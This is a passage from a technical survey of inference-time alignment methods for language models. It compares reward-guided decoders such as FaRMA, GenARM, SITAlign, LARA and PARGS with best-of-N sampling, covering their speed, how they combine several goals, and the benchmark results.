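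FaRMA, the reward model from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, removes the factor of k instead. It processes the current prefix once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 large, an output layer with 50,000 outputs would add about 9% to the computation in a pass, whereas scoring ten candidates separately would take nine more passes. Generating a summary took 2.99 seconds with FaRMA and 19.4 seconds with candidate-by-candidate scoring. GenARM and token-level controlled decoding save passes in the same way.

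In exchange, FaRMA must score every possible next token from the prefix alone. A scorer that takes the candidate as input can process the new text through all its layers, and Han and colleagues chose this approach for their single-output scorer. The FaRMA paper describes the method's quality as competitive with earlier guided decoders, so any loss of quality on its tasks seems to have been small.

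### Measurements on current models

Recent timings confirm that the size and number of the extra passes matter more than whether guidance acts on every token. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their operators' standing instructions, replaces the full reward model with a small output layer that scores tokens, which raised the time per token by 4%. The method also has a second signal, which comes from running the base model again and contrasting the results. Decoding with this signal alone took 2.02 times as long as plain decoding, and decoding with both took 2.18 times as long.

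*DoubtLess* (2026) steers a 32-billion-parameter model by running a 0.6-billion-parameter model twice per token. Instead of a reward, it uses the difference between the small model's logits under a "brief" and a "verbose" setting, but the added computation is calculated the same way as for a reward model of that size. The two passes add 2 × 0.6/32, or about 4%. On 14 problems, the steered model took 119 seconds per problem, against 156 without steering, because its reasoning was shorter. Across the full benchmarks, the reasoning shrank by 31%. If it shrank as much on these 14 problems, each token took about 11% longer, well above the 4% increase in computation.

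Guidance can also skip tokens where the base model is so confident that a moderate guidance weight would rarely change its choice. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guides Qwen models with a scorer that predicts how much text is still to come. Scoring the candidates at every step took 4.55 times as long as plain decoding, and skipping the steps where the base model was confident reduced this to 1.90 times. Both versions already reused cached results and scored the candidates together. Skipping might work less well with a helpfulness reward if the base model is sometimes confident about the wrong word.

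### Reusing guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of blanks rather than generating text from left to right. They fill in the blanks over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens they predict most confidently. To guide such a model, a decoder can provisionally fill all the blanks, score the result with a reward model, and add the gradient of that score to the logits. The gradient shows how changing each token would change the score. The reward model scores complete text, but the decoder must run it forwards and backwards after every token.

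In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) tested which parts of this work a decoder can reuse. Their method picks up to eight confident positions and computes the guidance once for all of them. It then fills the positions one at a time and updates the base model's logits after each, recomputing only a few positions around the latest token and the next. If the best token for a position has a probability below 0.5, the position stays blank until the next round of guidance.

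The table shows results for Dream-7B on JudgeBench, one of three prompt sets. The reward shown is for the best of four answers, and a separate 72-billion-parameter model rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Reward | Outside judge | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.52 | 3.97 | 10.8 |
| Guidance recomputed for every token | 2.53 | 4.05 | 37.3 |
| Guidance and logits both reused | 0.38 | 3.64 | 9.7 |
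| FastGuide | 2.08 | 4.02 | 9.6 |

Reusing the guidance reduces answer quality only slightly, but reusing the logits too makes the answers worse than with no guidance. Tokens chosen together may clash, and guidance makes this more common. Thaker and colleagues found at least one clashing pair on 58% of prompts without guidance and on 90% with it. Across two base models and the three sets of prompts, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as recomputing guidance for every token, and its reward stayed within 0.75 points of that method's.

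FastGuide scores 0.1 to 0.65 reward points higher than unguided best-of-4, which takes about as long. But the outside judge's scores for the two methods differ by 0.05 or less in all six comparisons, and the unguided answers score slightly higher in three of them. Recomputing guidance for every token gets slightly better scores from the judge, but on JudgeBench it takes as long as sampling about 14 unguided answers. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, best-of-14 would match its reward as long as the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt is at least 1.5 points.

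## Can one scorer serve several goals and several models?

A decoder can combine prefix scorers for several goals, and a scorer trained for one language model can steer other models in the same family. Neither requires retraining the language model. The open questions are how much weight each goal should get and how much a model can differ from the one the scorer was trained for before the scorer stops working well.

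### Adding the scores

Suppose goal $i$ has a reward $r_i$, a weight $w_i$ and a prefix scorer $V_i$. With two goals, the decoder adds $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$ to each token's logit, or keeps the block with the highest sum. If both scorers accurately predict their expected rewards, this sum equals the output of a scorer trained on the combined reward $w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

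Soft values, which the exact rule for the tilted distribution needs, do not add up in this way. Suppose half the endings of a prefix have a reward of 2 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and the other half have −2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. With equal weights, the combined reward is always 0. Each goal's expected reward is also 0, so the sum of the two is correct. At w = 1, however, each soft value is 1.32, and their sum is 2.65 instead of 0. A decoder that used the exact rule would therefore need a new scorer for every mix of goals.

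Mudgal and colleagues tested a mix of two goals with blockwise CD-FUDGE. Selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made the answers longer. They then added a negative reward for length at decoding time, which kept the length at the base model's level while still improving helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate was lower than without the length term, though they plot the drop without giving a number. We can't tell from this experiment whether some of the original gain came from a judge that favours long answers or the shorter answers were less helpful. PPO, DPO or IPO would have needed a new training run for each mix.

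GenARM combines goals at every token. Each goal has its own autoregressive reward model $\pi_i$, and the decoder samples from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Xu and colleagues tested their method, GenARM, by training one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then using both to steer Alpaca-7B. They raised the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 while lowering the harmlessness weight from 5 to 0, and GPT-4 judged the answers to 500 prompts on each goal separately. GenARM achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups, a method that averages the weights of separately trained models. It did about as well as reinforcement learning with a new run for each mix of goals. This is strong evidence that the same reward models can be reused for different mixes, at least with two goals and one small model.

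In one example, a user asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A DPO model trained for helpfulness explains how, and one trained for harmlessness only discourages it. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advises against impersonation but suggests quoting the official account or using a parody account.

### Setting thresholds instead of weights

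Weights are hard to choose because each reward has its own scale, and the user can't tell from a weight how safe the answers will be. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) replaces the weights on secondary goals with minimum scores. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's account of satisficing, in which people pursue one main goal and only require the others to be good enough.

Its method, SITAlign, chooses the next-token distribution that maximizes the main goal's value, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the expected value of every other goal above its threshold. The solution is again a weighted sum:

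$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\Big(w\,\big[V_1(z) + \textstyle\sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i V_i(z)\big]\Big)$$

The decoder sets the multipliers $\lambda_i$. A multiplier is zero when its threshold is already exceeded, and positive when the goal would otherwise fall short. Calculating the multipliers exactly at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation with a closed-form solution. In practice, it starts from a model already aligned to the main goal and estimates the values from completions, as in Transfer Q\*. With ten candidate tokens and two goals, this requires at least 20 completions per generated token.

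The SITAlign paper chose its harmlessness threshold by comparing reward scores with GPT-4's judgments. On a scale from −36 to 0, more than 90% of answers scoring −12 or higher were harmless. With a threshold at that level, SITAlign had a 22.3% higher win-or-tie rate for helpfulness than multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses fixed weights. However, MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so the results reflect different trade-offs. MOD might have matched SITAlign on both measures with a smaller harmlessness weight.

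### Calibrating a penalty for harm

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sets one penalty in advance for all prompts. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and limits the average cost to a budget τ. The decoder then uses the combined reward

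$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$$

The average cost under the tilted distribution never increases as λ rises. A binary search can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the budget, using sampled answers to a small set of calibration prompts.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and the budget is zero. At w = 1 and λ = 0, the first answer has a probability of 73%, and the average cost is 0.46. At λ = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely, so the average cost is 0 and the average reward is 1.5. Raising λ to 2 would cut the first answer's probability to 5%, but the average reward would drop to 1.05. The budget limits only the average cost, so even at λ = 0.5, half the answers exceed it.

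Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as exact for sequence-level samplers and a heuristic for token-level guidance. Even for best-of-N it is only approximate, because the calculation assumes the tilted distribution at a given w, while the strength of best-of-N depends on N. It still worked well in their tests. With Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-N answers exceeded the budget when λ was below the calibrated value of 0.6, and stayed within it but became less helpful when λ was higher.

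They also compared decoders on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward and cost models as judges. Among the decoding methods, Best-of-N with the calibrated penalty had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model on the same kind of constrained objective, did best overall. ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding with CD-Q produced less helpful but more harmless answers than the fine-tuned model they were steering. A well-chosen penalty evidently can't make up for poor prefix scores. The CD-Q result is less certain because the original code was unavailable and the team wrote its own version with help from a language model.

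By contrast, GPT-4o-mini rated CD-Q much higher, as the strongest of the token-level methods, and its scores for best-of-N hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that changing λ mainly affects cost models' scores.

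### Changing the shape of the reward

Even with a single goal, the learned reward may not be the best one to give the decoder. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward between 0 and B and the language model then responds with the tilted distribution for that reward. The designer wants the highest average *true* reward.

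The optimal choice gives B to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold $m(x)$ and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average true reward that the steered model then achieves on the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate it from ten sampled answers per prompt and replace the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve, $B\,\sigma(\alpha\,[r(x,y) - m(x)])$, where α controls the steepness.

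Their example is a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2. At w = 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With shaped rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%. But raising w to 3 with the original rewards would have the same effect, because with two answers only the reward gap multiplied by w matters.

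Adding a third answer shows how shaping the reward differs from increasing its weight. Suppose the three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and base probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02.

| Steering | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, w = 1 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| Threshold reward with B = 3, w = 1 | 1.92 | 0.93 |
| True reward, w = 1.93 | 2.05 | 0.93 |

The threshold reward gives a higher average true reward than the true reward itself does at the same w, but a lower one at the same divergence. The second result holds in general, because the tilted distribution for the true reward has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same divergence. The theoretical advantage of shaping comes from limiting the size of the reward instead of the divergence. Shaping may still help in practice, since bounding the reward prevents a few inflated scores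 from dominating.

Wang and colleagues tuned w for each unshaped decoder, then kept it fixed when they shaped the reward:

| Average reward | No guidance | ARGS | Shaped ARGS | Controlled decoding | Shaped controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
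| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The gains are consistent but small, and the comparison does not show whether a slightly larger w would have produced the same gains. GPT-4 rated the shaped versions as better than or equal to the unshaped ones in 66.8% of comparisons on average, so they won more often than they lost unless more than about a third of comparisons were ties. The Llama rows omit controlled decoding because it did not improve on the unsteered Llama model, even with the ordinary reward.

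Shaping also makes a scorer harder to reuse. The thresholds depend on how often the base model writes good answers, so a new base model needs new ones. Controlled decoding then also needs a new scorer trained on the newly shaped rewards.

### Writing the goal in the prompt

The scorer in *SyRuP* rates how well each candidate token follows the system prompt, where an operator sets the model's role, format or limits. The operator can therefore change the goal by writing a new instruction, without changing any weights.

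The scorer keeps the base model's internal states for the system prompt separate and, at each step, looks up the parts relevant to the text so far. It then produces a score $r_t(v)$ for each candidate token $v$. Training uses about 65,000 pairs of answers in which one follows the system prompt better than the other. An answer's reward is the average of its token scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the rewards of the two answers.

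At each step, the decoder picks from the base model's top k tokens the one with the highest

$$\ell_t(v) + \lambda_r\,r_t(v) + \lambda_c\,\big[\ell_t(v) - \ell_t^{\mathrm{neutral}}(v)\big]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the base model's logit, and $\ell_t^{\mathrm{neutral}}$ is its logit when a neutral placeholder replaces the system prompt. The last term needs no training and strengthens whatever effect the system prompt already has on the base model.

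GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on Multifaceted-Bench, whose system prompts did not appear in training:

| Base model | No guidance | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.81 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.91 | 4.32 |

SyRuP had the highest score on all five parts of the benchmark with all three models. On Qwen, its average was 5.58% higher than the best competing method's. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, it only matched the strongest baselines. IFEval is further from the training data and isn't graded by a language model, so this result suggests that SyRuP helps less with unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

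A single SyRuP scorer can thus serve many goals, but only one language model, because it reads that model's internal states.

### Moving a scorer to another model

Since a value depends on how one particular base model would finish the prefix, another model in principle needs its own scorer.

Suppose a small model can start a solution with an ambitious step, A, or a safe one, B. It succeeds 20% of the time after A and 50% after B. A larger model succeeds 90% of the time after A and 60% after B. Without guidance, the larger model chooses each step half the time and succeeds 75% of the time. If the small model's values guided that choice with w = 2, the larger model would choose B more often and, finishing without guidance, would succeed only 71% of the time. With its own values and the same w, it would succeed 79% of the time.

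Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q scorers for PaLM 2-XXS and used them unchanged on PaLM 2-S for answer length and on PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q did about as well as best-of-N, the strongest baseline. That is a surprisingly good result for helpfulness and harmlessness, where CD-Q had done worse than best-of-N on the model it was trained for. But they didn't train new scorers for PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-XS, so the experiment doesn't show how much new scorers would improve on the reused ones.

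How well a scorer works with a different model probably depends on the kind of reward. The model that continues the text has little effect on whether a block makes an answer longer or contains an insult, but it has a large effect on whether the first line of a proof leads to a finished proof. The tests covered rewards closer to length and insults than to proofs.

The CD-Q scorer also worked on a version of PaLM 2-XXS fine-tuned with DPO. Steering the DPO model with N = 8 gave a trade-off between win rate and divergence similar to that of steering the original model with N = 32, while sampling about a quarter as much text. The total divergence was about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from choosing blocks. This sum is approximate because the DPO figure is an average over unsteered DPO answers. The bound is 1.20 nats per block at N = 8 and 2.50 at N = 32, so these figures correspond to answers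 of about two blocks. At the same divergence, the combination was only slightly better than CD-Q alone, so the main gain from DPO was less sampling during decoding, but it required a training run, which reward guidance is supposed to avoid.

### Small reward models and large language models

GenARM avoids part of the objection because its reward model learns from preference pairs without reference to any base model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared every system with the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.

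GenARM beat DPO at the smallest size and nearly matched it at 13 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and the DPO version, without training anything larger than the 7-billion-parameter reward model. It also beat best-of-16 at every size. ARGS did worse than GenARM throughout, even though Xu and colleagues had cut its w from 1.5 to 0.4 to avoid gibberish.

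The results depend on the opponent, and GenARM's lead over best-of-16 is less secure than the main results suggest. Against GPT-4, GenARM closed about 50% of the gap at 70 billion parameters, or just over 60% after a correction for answer length. GenARM had a higher uncorrected win rate than best-of-16, but best-of-16 had a higher corrected rate than both GenARM and the DPO model at 70 billion. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, since the correction favors shorter answers. GenARM beat best-of-16 on both measures when the two were compared directly.

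Two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, could also steer Alpaca-65B toward both goals. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a competing model of that size for comparison.

### What has to match

Each of these transfers stayed within one model family, such as PaLM 2 or Tulu 2. Moving to another family raises a practical problem, because the scorer and the language model may not use the same tokens.

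| Method | What it needs from the language model | Can the scorer use another tokenizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished answers | Yes |
| Blocks | Continuations of a given prefix | Yes |
| ARGS | The top k tokens and their scores | In principle, by converting each candidate to text |
| Controlled decoding, token-level | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Not with a scorer that rates the whole vocabulary at once |
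| GenARM | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | No |
| SyRuP | Logits, internal states and output vectors | No, the scorer is built on the model |

GenARM multiplies the probabilities that two models give the same token, so both models need the same vocabulary in the same order. If entry 500 is "cat" in one model and "the" in the other, the product is meaningless. A reward model that takes text as input avoids this problem, but it may have to score a candidate that ends partway through a word. If the decoder scores blocks of 32 tokens, this can happen only once per block, and the decoder could move the boundary to the end of a word.

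A user who gets only text from a hosted model can use best-of-N, and can also use blockwise decoding if the service can continue a partial answer. ARGS also needs scores for the candidate tokens, and SyRuP needs access to the model's internals.

CD-FUDGE can train a scorer for a model that returns only text, whereas CD-Q also needs the model's next-token probabilities. Training with GenARM requires only preference pairs and a reward model with the right vocabulary.

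## How do token-level methods compare with search over whole answers?

In most direct comparisons, best-of-N has done better than token-level guidance. One likely reason is that the reward model only has to rank finished answers, which it was trained to do. A second, theoretical reason is that under certain conditions best-of-N comes close to the tilted distribution that RLHF targets.

### How close best-of-N comes to the tilted distribution

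*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved this for a simplified language model that draws every token independently from the same distribution. The reward of an answer is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and the decoder knows it exactly. Suppose an answer has m tokens and N is $e^{m\delta}$, where δ is the allowed divergence per token. If the tilted distribution has the same total divergence mδ from the base model, then

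$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi^{*}) = 0$$

To see why this is plausible, start from the formula for the tilted distribution, which implies for any distribution $\pi$ that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + w\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

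Best-of-N diverges from the base model by at most log N, which is mδ here. The first two terms therefore sum to at most zero, and the gap between best-of-N and the tilted distribution is at most w times the difference in average reward. That difference is small for long answers. The base model writes an answer as good as the tilted distribution's average with probability roughly $e^{-m\delta}$, so $e^{m\delta}$ samples are about enough to find one.

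The theorem requires N to grow exponentially with answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 128-token answer needs about 600 samples and a 256-token answer needs about 360,000. The limit concerns divergence per token, so the total can still grow with length. For example, a total of √m nats for an answer of m tokens would satisfy the theorem, and that total reaches 100 nats at 10,000 tokens.

Real language models don't draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text, which allows a penalty for repeated phrases but excludes a judgement on whether a whole argument is coherent.

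They also show when the two distributions are identical for a single choice from a continuous range of outputs. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that a given output beats. Best-of-N multiplies that output's probability density by $N u^{N-1}$, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by a constant times $e^{wr}$. The two agree if

$$r = b + \frac{N-1}{w}\,\log u$$

where b is the highest possible reward. Under this condition, the amount by which outputs fall short of b follows an exponential distribution with a mean of (N−1)/w. If that mean is 1 point, best-of-10 samples exactly from the tilted distribution at w = 9. With d equally likely outputs instead of a continuous range, the same reward formula leaves a divergence of about $N/[8(N-2)d^2]$, or 0.00002 nats for N = 10 and d = 100.

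These results all assume that the decoder selects by the true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes selection by an imperfect reward model and bounds how far the true reward falls short of the best achievable. The bounds depend on N, the size of the reward model's errors, and how much probability the base model gives to high-reward answers, so they don't guarantee that best-of-N will perform well with a bad reward model.

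### A direct comparison on three tasks

Rashid and colleagues also ran best-of-10 in the experiment that compared ARGS with PARGS, their method that uses a reward model trained on prefixes. The table shows the average rewards over 100 test samples per task.

| Average reward | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
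| Controlled decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

Best-of-10 was about a point ahead of every token-level method on dialogue and UltraFeedback. These leads are four to eight times their standard errors, so the small samples do not explain them. GPT-4 compared PARGS with best-of-10 and ranked them in the same order on each task:

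| Task | PARGS won | Tie | Best-of-10 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 36% | 11% | 53% |
| UltraFeedback | 29% | 19% | 52% |

GPT-4 preferred best-of-10 less often than its rewards would predict. On dialogue, its lead of 1.05 points corresponds to winning about 74% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, but it won only 60% of the comparisons that were not ties. Some of the extra reward apparently had little effect on GPT-4's choices.

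On summaries, Rashid and colleagues report that PARGS was significantly better than every method except PPO, a claim that would cover best-of-10. But PARGS led best-of-10 by only 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.2 on each average. A test that compares the two summaries of each post might still detect a difference that small. GPT-4's verdict adds little evidence, because two equally good methods would often split 100 comparisons 55 to 45. It is safer to treat PARGS and best-of-10 as tied on summaries.

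### Was the comparison fair?

The description of the experiment does not specify whether best-of-10 chose its answers with the same reward model that later graded them. If it did, best-of-10 was optimizing the grade directly, while PARGS was optimizing a different model's scores. GPT-4's judgments avoid this problem and still favour best-of-10 on two tasks, so any such advantage probably affects the size of best-of-10's lead more than whether it leads.

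Best-of-10 also used much more base-model computation, because it generated ten answers while PARGS generated one. A fairer test would have compared best-of-10 with the best of several PARGS answers. On dialogue, generating about seven PARGS answers would take as much computation as best-of-10 if the scorer can reuse its cached results. If rewards are normally distributed and PARGS answers vary as much as unguided ones, the best of seven would score about 1.9 points above plain sampling, compared with 1.6 for best-of-10.

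PARGS's answers seem varied enough for this. Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 50 UltraFeedback prompts and used ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of each pair overlapped. PARGS scored 0.203 and top-k sampling 0.230, where a lower score means more variety. But the researchers did not test the combination, and the calculation does not account for the risk that guidance and selection exploit the same errors in the reward model.

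Controlled decoding appears in the table only as CD-FUDGE. Rashid and colleagues justify this by noting that Mudgal and colleagues found the CD-FUDGE and CD-Q scorers about equally accurate at ranking finished answers. But CD-Q was far better at choosing blocks in the answer-length test, and blocks worked better than single tokens in most of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments. The low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of how controlled decoding performs in its best form.

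Human evaluators preferred PARGS's answers on UltraFeedback to those from ARGS, controlled decoding and DPO, but the evaluation did not include best-of-10, the only method that had beaten PARGS on reward.

### Why did summaries come out differently?

A natural guess is that GPT-2 large is too weak to write a good summary in ten attempts, which would hold best-of-10 back. The numbers don't support this. From the standard errors, the reward of top-k samples has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points on summaries, 2.1 on dialogue and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. We can use these to compare the gains across tasks:

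| Gain over top-k sampling, in standard deviations | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARGS | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.11 |

Best-of-10 did about as well on summaries as on dialogue. The result was different because PARGS did unusually well.

The size of the scorer may be part of the reason. The scorer for summaries had almost half as many parameters as GPT-2 large, while the one for dialogue was about one-twentieth the size of Llama-2-7B. A small scorer may be able to improve GPT-2's output but do little for the output of a model with 7 billion parameters. Summaries of Reddit posts are also short, so scoring errors have fewer tokens over which to build up. The summarization scorer also had the advantage of being a trained reward model before Rashid and colleagues trained it on prefixes.

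The amount of prefix data explains little. PARGS used twice as many prefixes as original examples for summaries and 1.5 times as many for the other tasks. On summaries, the reward was 2.36 with twice as many prefixes and 2.32 with 1.5 times as many, though it fell to 1.64 with no more prefixes than original examples. Separating the remaining explanations would require running several base models on the same task with the same scorer.

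### Tree search over instructions and answers

Some methods search over many answers at once and also score them before they are complete. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, DARWIN, in *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models*. It generates answers from modified versions of the user's instruction, which lets the search reach text that the original wording would rarely produce. After every m tokens, the reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the search replaces low-scoring ones with high-scoring ones before continuing.

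Hung and colleagues report that DARWIN beat both best-of-N and ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where a language model judges the answers. It performed about as well as models trained on preference data. DARWIN also modifies the instructions, which alone would give a search more varied answers to choose from, so its lead over best-of-N may not come from scoring unfinished answers.

The project page for an earlier version, *Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (2024), also reports that DARWIN kept improving with more iterations, while the other methods soon levelled off. DARWIN's win rates were also higher when m was larger, which meant the reward model intervened less often. This fits the results for controlled decoding, where longer blocks generally did better.

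*TreeBoN* (2024), which also combines tree search with best-of-N, offers a possible explanation. For answers longer than 128 tokens, the reward model's score after a third of the answer had little correlation with its score for the whole, even when the cut came at the end of a segment. A tree search that discards branches based on such early scores would often discard the wrong ones. Li and colleagues' favourable results for scoring segments came from answers of up to 128 tokens.

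### ARGS and best-of-N on newer models

Three recent papers each tested ARGS and best-of-N on newer models as baselines for a new method. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) used two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, each with a reward model of the same size. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) ran best-of-N with 1,024 samples per prompt and graded the answers with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

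The table shows some of their results. Yuan and colleagues ran the tests on AdvBench, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The tests on HEx-PHI and MMLU-Pro, and the one with Gemini as judge, are from the GGRO paper. Kanai and colleagues ran the tests with UltraRM. Lower numbers are better for harmful answers and successful attacks.

| Base model | Test and judge | N | No guidance | ARGS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
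| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | AdvBench, harmful answers by a classifier | 64 | 66.0% | 26.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | AdvBench, harmful answers by a classifier | 64 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | TruthfulQA, truthful answers by a judge model | 64 | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K, correct answers | 64 | 32.0% | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HEx-PHI, successful attacks | 64 | 54.0% | 43.1% | 34.3% |
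| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF, score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 8.03 | 8.12 | 8.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 64 | 44.1% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HEx-PHI, successful attacks | 64 | 67.8% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 64 | 39.5% | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | SHP, score from UltraRM | 1,024 | – | −3.94 | −2.38 |
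| Gemma-3-4B | HH-RLHF, score from UltraRM | 1,024 | – | −11.11 | −2.60 |

Best-of-N was ahead on most of these tests. Its lead was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where ARGS made the model much worse. ARGS nearly matched best-of-N on MMLU-Pro with the 8-billion-parameter model, so it can help with questions that have a correct answer. But with the smaller model and its weaker reward model, ARGS reduced accuracy on the same benchmark.

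The main exception is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. ARGS gave fewer harmful answers than best-of-64 on all four models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The difference was 18 points on the smallest fine-tuned model but only three requests out of 520 on the 8-billion-parameter one. ARGS can change the opening words of a compliant answer, whereas best-of-N can only help if one of the sampled answers happens to begin differently.

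Part of this advantage may come from vague or repetitive answers, which a classifier will also pass. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ARGS was as truthful as best-of-64 with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 87% of its answers were informative, compared with 98% for best-of-64. With the other three models, best-of-64 was more truthful by 5 to 23 points.

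The computing budgets differed, but best-of-N did not always use more time. In the GGRO tests, 100 dialogue answers took 212 minutes with ARGS and 201 with best-of-64, so best-of-64's higher Gemini score did not come from extra time. Yuan and colleagues measured 63 seconds per answer for ARGS and 7 for best-of-64. Wang and colleagues measured 14 seconds per ARGS answer in their reward-shaping experiments, so these times depend heavily on the implementation and hardware. Best-of-1024, however, generates 1,024 candidates for each answer, which few users would accept.

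Kanai and colleagues found that ARGS scored below best-of-1024 in all 12 combinations of dataset, base model and reward model. They attribute this to reward models trained on whole answers. All three papers guided ARGS with such models, and their main comparisons include no version of controlled decoding. The papers are therefore good evidence against ARGS with an off-the-shelf reward model, but weak evidence against token-level guidance in general. GenARM, which trains a reward model that scores each token, beat best-of-16 in a direct comparison by Xu and colleagues.

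### Answers that best-of-N cannot reach

Best-of-N can return an answer at most N times as often as the base model writes it, because the answer has to appear among the samples first. If one answer in 1,000 is good, the chance that at least one of N samples is good is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

which is 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern on AdvBench. The less likely the base model was to write a safe answer to a request, the more samples best-of-N needed to find one.

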